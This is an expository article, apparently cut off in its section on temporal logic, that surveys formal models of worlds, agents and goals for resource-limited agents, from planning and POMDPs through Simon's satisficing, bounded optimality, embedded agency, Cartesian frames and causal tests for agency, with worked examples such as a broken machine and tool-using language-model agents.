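# Formal definitions of worlds, agents and goals for agents with limited resources

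## Worlds, policies and the ideal rational agent

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them, such as a chess program, a firm or a person. To reason about an agent exactly, we specify the world it acts in, the rule by which it picks actions, and the goal by which the results are judged. Classical theory concerns an ideal agent, which always picks the action with the best expected result and uses no time or memory to find it. People, firms and computer programs need time and memory to choose, know only part of their situation, and may not be free to use every means at hand. Theories of bounded rationality concern what it means for such agents to choose well. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's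 *Bounded Rationality*.

### From certain outcomes to hidden states

The simplest formal world comes from automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions in advance. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) defines this world by five items: a finite set of states, one initial state, a set of goal states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A state describes everything that matters to the problem.

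In their example, a person is inside or outside a house, with or without the keys, and the door is locked or open, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. In the initial state, the person is inside without the keys and the door is locked. The goal states are the two in which the person is outside with the keys. Some actions work only in some states. For example, the person cannot open the locked door without the keys. The plan "get keys, open door, leave" is a complete solution because it leads from the initial state to a goal state.

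Planning researchers call this setting classical planning. It makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows the initial state completely, every action has exactly one outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent acts. Once the agent has a plan, it can carry it out without observing the world, because it can already predict everything it would observe.

Even so, planning here is hard. Aiello and Georgievski take a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, and count 45 million versions of the action "load this container on this truck at this place". Planners describe such a world with variables rather than listing every state, as in STRIPS, a planning program that the Stanford Research Institute developed in 1971 for the robot Shakey. In STRIPS, each action has preconditions, a list of facts that it makes true and a list of facts that it makes false. Deciding whether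 any plan exists for a problem in this form is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This is a worst-case result, and Aiello and Georgievski warn that it may be a poor guide to typical problems.

Real actions can fail, so the next kind of world assigns probabilities to their outcomes. A controlled Markov process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. Adding a reward, a number for each action in each state, gives a Markov decision process, or MDP. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) leave out the reward in *General agents contain world models* so that they can study one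 agent with many goals in the same world.

When the outcomes of actions are probabilistic, a fixed sequence of actions no longer counts as a solution, because the third action may make no sense if the second has gone wrong. The agent needs a rule that specifies what to do in every situation that could come up.

Richens and colleagues state their assumptions openly, and they are the usual ones:

- The world is finite.
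- It is stationary, so the transition probabilities do not change over time.
- It is communicating, so from every state some sequence of actions can lead to every other state.

Stationarity is a weaker assumption than it looks. If a drill gets blunter with use, the modeller can include its bluntness in the state, which keeps the rule constant but makes the set of states larger. The third assumption, that the world is communicating, has no similar fix. It implies that an agent can recover from any mistake, but many real mistakes are permanent.

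So far the agent always sees which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, it receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate this with a robot in an office building whose corridors look alike. The robot sometimes stays where it is when it tries to move, and sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. A POMDP is an MDP with a finite set of observations and an observation rule O(o | s′, a), which is the probability that the agent receives observation o after action a has brought the world to state s′.

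Kaelbling and colleagues deliberately have no separate category of actions for looking and asking, because nearly every action both changes the agent's situation and gives it information. If the robot stops to ask the way, it also loses time, and if it drives on and crashes, it learns that it was in a dead end. The observation rule covers both cases, so the agent can weigh information and progress using the same measure.

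POMDP theory still assumes that the agent has what Kaelbling and colleagues call a "complete and correct model of the world dynamics". The agent doesn't know which state it is in, but it knows all the possible states and the probability of each outcome of every action. Not knowing what the possible states are is a different and worse problem.

### A world made of database rows

Researchers now use the same definitions for language models that work through software tools. Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *World State Generator*, built thousands of small artificial worlds to train such agents. In their tool-use worlds, the things that exist are rows in a database, such as invoices and support tickets. The actions are 22 to 36 tools that search, list, read, create and update these rows. The goal comes both as a sentence that the agent reads, such as "Put the invoice Acme Consulting through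 for payment", and as a check that a program runs on the final table.

The state is the content of the tables at a given moment, and each tool's code supplies the transition rule. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) defines an action as a tool's name together with its arguments, since the same tool does different things to different rows. The observation is the text the tool returns. Lists come back ten rows to a page, so an agent sees only part of a large table at a time.

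In one run from this world, the agent finds the Acme invoice and calls the tool that submits it for payment. The call fails because the invoice is still a draft. The goal sentence didn't mention approval; that rule is part of the transition function, and the agent learns of it from the error. It then approves the invoice as an added step and submits it again. Such detours were common when Jeong and colleagues ran three open models in these tool worlds. In 68 to 78 percent of the runs, depending on the model, at least one state in the agent's plan failed to come about. Between 79 and 95 percent of the runs still reached the goal. The researchers had checked beforehand that each goal was reachable from the initial state, so no run failed because the task was impossible.

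In tau-bench, the best-known test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer whose problem the agent must solve. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) formalizes the test as a POMDP whose state consists of a snapshot of the database and the customer's private situation. The agent can call a tool, which has a fixed result, or send a message, to which the customer's reply is random. In the telecom tasks, as *J-tau* (2026) explains, the customer also has tools and so can change the state. A classical planner would have to rule out such changes. A POMDP conveniently handles them by making the customer part of the transition rule, though this represents a person only as a set of probabilities.

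Judging success by the state rather than by the agent's report matters in practice. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which presents a test from the software company Salesforce with 555 such tasks, describes an agent that checked out a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was fine, and it had called the right tools in the right order. The error showed only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155. Across sixteen systems, the share of tasks that passed every check ranged from 64.32 to 83.60 percent. Grading four of the systems on their replies alone produced scores that were 10.5 to 11 points too high. The agents themselves may be unable to notice such an error, because a tool's response can leave out changes that the call made in other records. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) centres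 on this difficulty.

These worlds also challenge the assumption of a fixed list of actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explicitly assumes such a list and dynamics that stay constant within an episode. But the agent in *RS-Claw* (2026), which analyses satellite and aerial images, starts with few tools and gains more as it reads their documentation. The formalism can still describe this agent if somebody can write a complete list of tools from the start. As with the blunt drill, the change then goes into the state, which records the tools the agent can currently call.

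In *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026) sort worlds by whether their contents are explicit, how slowly their basic concepts change, and how much of the state is open to inspection. Enterprises, financial systems and games do well on these criteria. Driving on open roads and robotics in unknown spaces do poorly, because the agent must first work out from raw perception what exists. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina have their own platform for enterprise worlds, so they are not neutral, but the division seems right. A finite list of states can describe a firm's accounting database almost exactly, but it greatly simplifies a street.

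### Histories, policies and beliefs

An agent that cannot see the state has to go by what has happened so far. Its history at step t is the sequence of observations and actions up to that point:

h_t = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, a_(t−1), o_t)

A policy assigns an action to every possible history. In the more general version that Zhu uses, it assigns a probability to each action given the history. A policy describes only behaviour, not the program that produces it, so very different programs can have the same policy.

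A policy depends on the whole history because the latest observation may not be enough to choose the right action. In the office building, a robot that used only its latest observation would do the same thing at every junction that looked the same, wherever it was. If the agent sees the state of an MDP directly and knows the transition rule, it needs only the current state, plus the number of steps left if time is limited.

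The number of possible histories grows quickly with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows even faster. Suppose an agent has three actions, and each can produce two observations. A deterministic policy fixes the agent's actions, so under any one policy only the observations can vary. Over three steps, the agent may therefore have to decide in 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations, which gives it 3⁷ = 2,187 deterministic policies to choose from. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and roughly 10⁴⁸⁸ policies.

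A belief condenses the history. It is a probability distribution over states: for every state s, the probability b(s) that the world is in s now. After each action a and observation o, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by the factor in front gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

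Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third. The other three squares look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. At first the agent gives the first, second and fourth squares a probability of one third each. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives probabilities of 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 for the four squares. The agent would have seen the goal if it were in the third square, so that square's probability becomes 0 and the others rescale to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second move east, still without seeing the goal, the agent gives the fourth square a probability of 0.736, so it has a fairly good idea of where it is even though the squares it could be in look identical.

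A correctly computed belief b is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, which means that an agent that has b could not improve its estimate of the present state or raise its expected reward by knowing more of the history. The agent can therefore forget its past and keep only b, provided that its model of the world is right and it computes b without error.

### Expected utility and the ideal agent

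To rank policies one needs a measure of how good their results are. A utility function u gives each course of events a number, higher meaning better. A policy does not settle which course of events will occur, only how probable each one is, so its expected utility is the average over all courses of events τ, each weighted by its probability:

EU(π) = Σ P(τ | π) × u(τ)

Planning towards target states is the special case in which u is 1 if the agent reaches a target and 0 otherwise. Expected utility is then the probability of success, which Richens and colleagues' optimal agent maximises. In an MDP or a POMDP with a fixed number of steps, u is usually the sum of the rewards.

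The standard justification for using the average, rather than the best or worst case, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between prospects. A prospect is a list of consequences with their probabilities, such as an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states three conditions on such preferences.

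1. Ordering: the agent can compare any two prospects, and if it likes P at least as well as Q, and Q at least as well as R, then it likes P at least as well as R.
2. The Archimedean condition: if Q lies between P and R in the ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
3. Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, then a mixture of P with R is at least as good as the same mixture of Q with R.

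If an agent's preferences meet all three conditions, it ranks prospects exactly as if it computed expected utilities with some function u. The theorem is about the pattern of an agent's preferences, and an agent could show this pattern without calculating expected utilities.

An ideal agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility in its world, and uses no time or memory to find that policy. It does not have to know the true state, but it holds the correct belief given its history and takes the best action given that belief.

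There is a recipe for the best policy, and it runs backwards from the end. On the last step the agent should take the action with the highest expected reward under its current belief. With that settled for every possible belief, the value of each action on the second-to-last step follows: its immediate reward plus the expected value of the last step, averaged over the observations that might come in between. In general, with k steps to go,

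V_k(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) × V_(k−1)(b after a and o) ]

where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and V₀ is zero. The best action depends on how many steps remain. Kaelbling and colleagues note that an agent generally chooses quite differently on the last step of its life from when it has a long life ahead. The recipe is far cheaper than comparing 10⁴⁸⁸ policies one by one, but it has to consider every action and every observation that might follow. With three actions and two observations, the number of histories it may have to cover grows sixfold with every step, to about ten million at the tenth.

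### Simon's objection

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, thought that no one could carry this out. He wrote that the classical rules require a chooser to attach a definite value to every possible outcome, which means first being able to say what all the outcomes are. The chooser must also be able to rank any two outcomes, and must either know which outcome each option will bring or have probabilities for all of them. Simon called these demands severe and found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform, or could perform, such computations in situations of any complexity.

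His alternative replaces the many grades of value with two, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by the chooser's aspiration level. The chooser looks at options one after another and takes the first satisfactory one. This strategy later became known as satisficing.

Simon illustrated it with someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that this rule treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 alike, even though $25,000 is better. His main answer was that offers for a house tend to come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so she never has both offers to choose between. In the appendix he worked out what an ideal seller would do. Each day, she sets her lowest acceptable price equal to the price she can expect if the house does not sell that day and she sets her prices optimally from then on. The solution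 is worked out backwards from the final day, as in the recipe for a POMDP, and it requires nearly complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without that information starts with a high price and adjusts it after seeing what offers come in, which Simon thought people were capable of doing.

He roughly estimated that in chess, sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, and stopped when he found one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each of the two positions he tried.

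Satisficing also has gaps, which Simon acknowledged. There may be no satisfactory option, or there may be several, in which case the choice depends on the order in which the agent examines them. He suggested that the aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are not, but he called this principle vague. An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also widen its search. Simon distinguished the options available to an agent from the smaller set it considers, and a persistent agent considers more of the available options before it lowers its aspiration level. None of this determines what the initial level should be, and if the level is low enough, any option counts as satisfactory.

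Economists have often preferred a different solution, in which the agent counts the resources it uses for thinking against the value of the outcome and maximises as before. Simon had already objected in 1955 that a chooser does not generally know how much effort further thinking will take or what it will bring. The world can also change while the agent thinks. *Computational Limits*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, points out that it is not much use to take ten minutes to work out what would have been the best thing to do ten minutes ago. A later proposal, bounded optimality, aims instead for the best program that a given machine can run.

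The objection counts heavily against expected utility as a description of how people decide, and against the recipe as practical advice in any large world. It does much less damage to expected utility as a standard for judging decisions, because we can measure how far an agent falls short of the ideal without assuming that the agent could have reached it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Simon's early writings kept expected utility as such a standard.

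### A machine with an unknown fault

Such shortfalls are easy to compute in a small example. A broken machine has either fault A, with probability 0.6, or fault B, with probability 0.4. An agent has three steps, and in each one it can repair the machine for fault A, repair it for fault B, or take a diagnostic reading. The right repair fixes the machine and the wrong one wrecks it permanently. Each reading is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The agent scores 1 if the machine works at the end and 0 if it doesn't, minus 0.05 for each reading. Any steps left after a repair change neither the machine nor the score.

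The POMDP for this example has four states: fault A, fault B, working and wrecked. A reading does not change the state and gives one of two observations, "A" or "B". The agent initially assigns probability 0.6 to fault A and 0.4 to fault B. Every action takes one step, so the agent can take at most two readings and still have time for a repair. The world is finite and its rules never change, but it is not communicating, because no action leads out of the wrecked state.

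An agent that knows the fault makes the right repair immediately and scores 1.00. An agent that uses only the starting probabilities does best by immediately repairing for fault A, which gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. Taking readings can make up part of the 0.40 difference but never all of it, because readings reduce utility and are sometimes wrong.

How much of it a given agent makes up depends on limits to its knowledge, planning and tools. The agent may not know which fault the machine has, how reliable the readings are, or even that fault B exists. It may not think through all three steps before it acts. It may also be allowed only one reading, or none without permission.

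## Agents: behaviour, program and boundary

A policy does not specify what produces an agent's behaviour, or whether anything could produce it in time. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) distinguish an agent's behaviour, its program and the machine that runs the program.

### Function, program and architecture

Their agent function f is a deterministic policy whose histories contain only observations. Leaving out the agent's past actions loses no information, because a deterministic agent's past actions follow from its past observations. The possible actions include the null action, which the agent outputs while it is still thinking.

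The agent program is code that takes in an observation and keeps an internal state, such as a half-finished calculation. The architecture M is the machine that runs it. In each time step M executes a finite number of the program's instructions, updates the internal state and puts out an action:

M(program, internal state, observation) → (new internal state, action)

Running a program l on a machine M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M). The same program can produce different agent functions on two machines, because it reaches decisions earlier on the faster one. The action that follows an observation need not be a response to it, since a slow program may still be processing a much earlier observation.

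Some agent functions have no program that produces them on a given machine. Those that do have one are the feasible functions:

Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M }

A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right output, and feasible only if some program returns it at the right moment. Memory also limits which functions a machine can compute. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many different programs (2^67,108,864), while infinitely many functions are computable.

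In the broken-machine example, consider the policy of taking a reading in step 1 and then making the repair it indicates. An architecture that interprets readings instantly can repair in step 2. One that needs an extra step outputs the null action in step 2 and repairs in step 3. It gets the same score, because the delay carries no penalty here. If the architecture needs two extra steps, the decision arrives in step 4, when the episode is over. The program still computes the right answer, but no program on this architecture can use a reading in time. The best feasible policy is to repair for fault A without taking a reading, which scores 0.60.

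In Russell and Subramanian's example of tournament chess, the ideal agent function is the one that scores the most points on average against a population of grandmasters. A program that searches every line of play to the end and then picks the best move is easy to write, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. When a player's time runs out, a flag on the clock falls and that player loses. The fall of the flag is an observation like any other, but the program does not respond to it because it is still searching. Its agent function consists of a very long series of null actions, followed by an excellent move after the game is lost.

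Since the ideal function is usually not feasible, Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality as the standard instead. Their definitions still separate the agent from its world. The agent and the world exchange only observations and actions, the machine M is fixed, and no event in the world can alter the program.

### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that no real agent is separate from its world in this way. They compare two characters, Alexei, who plays a video game, and Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, is in Alexei's position.

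Their first premise is that Emmy is smaller than her world. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, points out that an agent larger than its world could hold an exact model of it and think through every course of action. An agent inside the world has no straightforward way to do this, because a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. Bayes' rule works by shifting probability among candidate worlds, so if the true world is too big to be among the candidates, the agent has no correct hypothesis to settle on.

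An agent cannot simulate itself and all its surroundings in full before the events happen, but it may still have very accurate models of small parts of the world. How much this limit matters depends on how much detail the agent needs. A robot can plan its route through an office with a map that leaves out the carpets. An agent can even hold its own complete source code, since a programming technique called quining lets a program refer to its own text.

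The second premise is that Emmy consists of the same kind of parts as everything else. Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom, but Emmy's parts can break or work against each other. If she wants to save the world and gives a subsystem the task of raising money for it, the subsystem may pursue money even when that harms the world. There may also be copies of her. When two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether each should choose as though it controlled both.

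Third, the world can change Emmy, and she can change herself. She may be able to improve her own program, but she then needs some assurance that the improved version will keep her goals. One could try making her program and machine part of the world's state, like the sharpness of a drill that gets blunter with use, so that the transition rule updates them along with everything else. But her later policy would then be an outcome of her earlier actions, and the formalism would no longer have a fixed agent function to evaluate.

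The last premise is that an ideal agent chooses by comparing the results of all its available actions. This requires every action to have a result, including those the agent won't take. In Alexei's game every action does, because the game is a function from button presses to pictures. But Emmy's world contains only the action she takes. If she is certain that she won't take some action, its probability is 0, and the probability of any result given that action is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

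Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five brings more than the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. With a long enough search the agent always takes the five, even though this rule looks safe. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".

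1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the five.
2. It is then false that the agent takes the ten. In logic, an if-then sentence with a false condition counts as true, so both halves of P are true.
3. The agent can go through steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any sentence for which one can prove this is itself provable.
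5. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

They admit to cheating slightly, because the agent takes the ten only by default. Practical systems don't generally choose by searching for proofs about their own code. Still, the example shows that "what would happen if I did otherwise" has no obvious definition for an agent that can predict itself, and that more thinking does not correct the error.

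*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of open problems and does not prove that the ordinary definitions must fail. A chess program interacts with its world only through a narrow channel, so treating it like Alexei, the paper's example of an agent separate from its environment, does little harm. The approximation gets worse when an agent can run commands on the computer that stores its own program.

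### Cartesian frames

One reply is to keep the division between agent and world but treat it as a matter of choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) starts from a set W of possible worlds, each a complete outcome. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a world in W to each pair of an option and a state. It can be written as a matrix with a row for each option and a column for each state.

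In a talk also titled *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) works through a small example in which the weather is rain or sun and the agent either carries an umbrella or doesn't.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

The agent can ensure a set of worlds if some row lies entirely inside it. The agent controls the set if it can ensure both the set and its complement. In this frame the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, since the top row is {ur, us} and the bottom row is {nr, ns}. It cannot ensure {ur, ns}, the set of worlds where it has an umbrella exactly when it needs one, because each row contains one world outside that set.

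Now let the agent know the weather before it chooses. It gains two more options, and the frame gains two more rows.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

The third row is {ur, ns}, so the agent can now ensure that set, and the fourth row lets it ensure the complement. Rain has also become observable. Garrabrant defines "observable" to mean that for any two of its options, the agent also has the option of doing the first if it rains and the second if it doesn't. The frame therefore represents knowledge by giving the agent more rows to choose from. He proves that nothing can be both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one state. If the agent can observe rain, every column lies entirely inside or entirely outside the set of rainy worlds, so the agent's choice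 of row doesn't affect whether it rains.

The broken machine has the same matrix. The repairs for faults A and B correspond to taking the umbrella and not taking it, and the faults themselves correspond to rain and sun. The machine works in the worlds that correspond to ur and ns. An agent can ensure that the machine works if and only if it knows which fault the machine has.

A reading that is right 80 percent of the time does not change this. The environment now includes cases in which the reading is wrong, so no row leads to a working machine in every column. Frames contain no probabilities, so they cannot show that an agent with a fairly good instrument is better off than an agent with none. Garrabrant and colleagues list probability as something still to be added. The definition of control is also strict. In Garrabrant's example, a third column represents a meteor that might strike before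 the agent is born. Every row then contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing.

Frames are more useful for moving the boundary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. In any weather, the country road is worth 6 to her and the highway 5. In an operation they call committing, she rules out ever taking the country road and becomes a smaller agent with one row fewer, and the most she can guarantee drops from 6 to 5.

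Another operation, externalizing, turns some of the agent's choices into part of the environment. For example, a two-person team can count as a single agent whose rows are pairs of choices. Externalizing one member's choices moves them into the columns, along with other parts of the environment such as the weather, and leaves the other member as the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that whenever one agent is part of another in their sense, some commitment followed by some externalization turns the larger agent into the smaller.

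*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in a blog series on the theory, claims that many problems with traditional models "either disappear or become easier to address". This is right for the problem of the fixed boundary but less convincing for the others. Nothing in a matrix limits how many rows an agent can consider or how long it takes to compare them. Every cell is also filled in, even in rows that the agent will never choose, whereas the agent in the five-and-ten problem has trouble working out what those cells contain.

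### A world that is always larger

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, have taken up the premise that the world is larger than the agent. Khurram Javed of the University of Alberta calls it the big world hypothesis and has since developed it with Richard Sutton. According to a summary of his talk in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), the hypothesis is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Such an agent does better to keep adapting an approximate policy to its present circumstances than to settle on a permanent one. It must also choose what to remember. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) write in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that it has to "ingest, retain, and eject the right information".

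Researchers usually study agents with limited resources by imposing an artificial limit, such as a cap on memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such limits are arbitrary and prevent researchers from seeing what happens when an agent grows. They instead make the agent part of the world, so it stays smaller than the world however large it gets.

They illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The next colour of each cell depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. These rules are enough to simulate any computer. An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells, some of which serve as inputs, some as outputs and the rest as internal state. A cell's colour two steps ahead depends on the 24 cells around it, and the region that can affect it grows with each further step.

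Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the familiar picture of agent and environment holds if, over some fixed number of steps, everything outside the agent's internal cells that can affect them lies in the input cells. The rest of the grid is then a POMDP, and the agent is a policy with a memory. This gives Alexei's clean boundary a precise meaning inside a world like Emmy's. The boundary can fail if a pattern drifts into the internal cells from a side without inputs, because the pattern can then alter or destroy the agent without the agent having observed anything.

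They propose interactivity as a goal for such an agent. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but it can learn to predict that behaviour from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower the agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that stops learning. They prove that the agent's size limits its interactivity. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks, which are standard in modern AI, struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which are mathematically much simpler, sustained more of it as they grew.

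In this setting any agent that stops learning is suboptimal. This result depends largely on the goal, since interactivity rewards continued learning by definition. The broken machine is also in a very large world, but once an agent has worked out the best policy for it, the agent has nothing more to learn. Whether a big world requires endless adaptation depends on how much of the world is relevant to the goal, and Javed allows for this by writing "for many problems".

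### Which systems are agents?

None of these definitions separates agents from other things. Russell and Subramanian call any physical entity an agent if we wish to view it in terms of perceptions and actions. In a Cartesian frame, one can swap the rows and columns and treat the weather as the agent that chooses whether to rain on someone with an umbrella.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter test in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes this test, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

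Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that has had time to learn this will start to go left, and the test is designed to detect this change of policy.

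The experimenter can use the same method to find out what the mouse wants. She makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and then changes how slippery the ice is. The mouse no longer responds to the change, which indicates that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this method into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither.

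Their proof that the labels are always correct assumes that every agent chooses optimally after every change the experimenter makes, which is demanding for agents with limited resources. Suppose someone swaps the effects of the two repairs on the broken machine, so that the repair for A now fixes fault B. An agent that cannot work out the consequences in time will carry on as before, so in this experiment it will look like the rock. Under weaker conditions, the algorithm can still find decisions, but it may also label other things as decisions. Even then, the agent's policy must be able to respond to the changes.

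Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on what one counts as part of the system. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat on the wall will still switch the device on when the room is cold, so by the causal test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not, because nothing changes it any more.

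*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by contrast, disregards how a system came about. It counts a system as an agent if one can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and its behaviour as a solution to a POMDP. A drawback is that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it "acts", although these actions affect nothing real.

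Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, think that no such definition can settle the matter alone. They start from four conditions that they take largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine:

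- One can draw the boundary around a person with a stick so that it includes the stick or leaves it out.
- The source of an action depends on which variables one puts in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues themselves accept.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees.
- A rule that turns the heating on when it gets cold is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, and fixed if only a change in the rule counts.

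Together these choices make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues claim that a system has agency only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave for later work a formal proof and a method for choosing frames.

The two papers differ less about the thermostat than their titles suggest, because both make the answer depend on where one draws the system's boundary. They disagree once the boundary is fixed. Under the causal test, the ordinary thermostat does not adapt in the relevant sense, because its rule stays the same when the heater changes. The broken thermostat fails for the same reason, whatever goal an observer attributes to it. But Abel and colleagues hold that counting only changes in the rule is itself part of a frame, and that it is not a mistake to count changes in output instead.

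Neither paper uses a language model as an example, but the tests also apply to one. In a tool-calling loop, a program sends text to the model, runs the tool call the model writes, adds the result to the text, and repeats. Suppose someone secretly swaps two tools, so that "approve" rejects an invoice and "reject" approves it. The model's first call will be the same as before. If it calls "approve", the tool will return the invoice marked as rejected, and the model may well try the other tool.

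Whether this counts as adaptation depends on what an episode is. The mouse has to change its policy between episodes, and what it does within an episode does not count. A policy covers every history, and the model would have responded to the same text in the same way before the swap. If a whole run is one episode, the loop therefore has a fixed policy and fails, as the thermostat does. If each call is an episode, the growing text acts as a memory from which the system learns, and the loop passes. The training process may pass either way, since training with the swapped tools would probably have produced a model that makes different calls.

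Abel and colleagues could take this as support and add further choices. The boundary might enclose only the model, or also the accumulated text, the tools, and the random numbers that select each word. The goal might be to get the invoice paid or to continue a text plausibly. Kenton and colleagues would accept that the boundary is a choice but resist saying the same of the goal. Once the variables and the length of an episode are fixed, observers can change what the tools do and see whether the system adapts to get the invoice paid or just continues the text plausibly. Two observers who disagree about the goal can run the same experiment.

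The causal test is more convincing here. Abel and colleagues show that the answer depends on a frame, but they also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The question being asked determines which test is relevant. Someone who wants to know whether an office assistant will work around a broken tool needs to test the running loop, including its text, while someone who wants to know what kind of behaviour a company's training rewards needs to test the training process. These two tests can give different results for the same model.

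## Goals: target states, ordered tasks, rewards and utilities

To judge whether a system pursues a goal, or how well, we first have to write the goal down. Researchers mostly use one of four forms, none of which can express every task: a set of target states, a formula of temporal logic, a reward summed over the steps, or a utility for each whole course of events.

### Target states and temporal logic

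Classical planners use the simplest form, a set of target states. For the broken machine, this set contains one state, "working". Simon's division of outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory also defines a target set. Such a goal depends only on which states the agent reaches, so it cannot include requirements about how the agent reaches them. Suppose a firm wants somebody to approve every invoice before it goes out for payment. If the final accounts are the same whether approval came before or after, no set of target states can express this rule.

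Linear temporal logic, or LTL, does capture it. An LTL formula is true or false of a whole course of events. It combines statements about single steps, such as "the machine works", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. "Next", written ○, means that a statement holds one step later. "Eventually", written ◇, means it holds at some point, however late.

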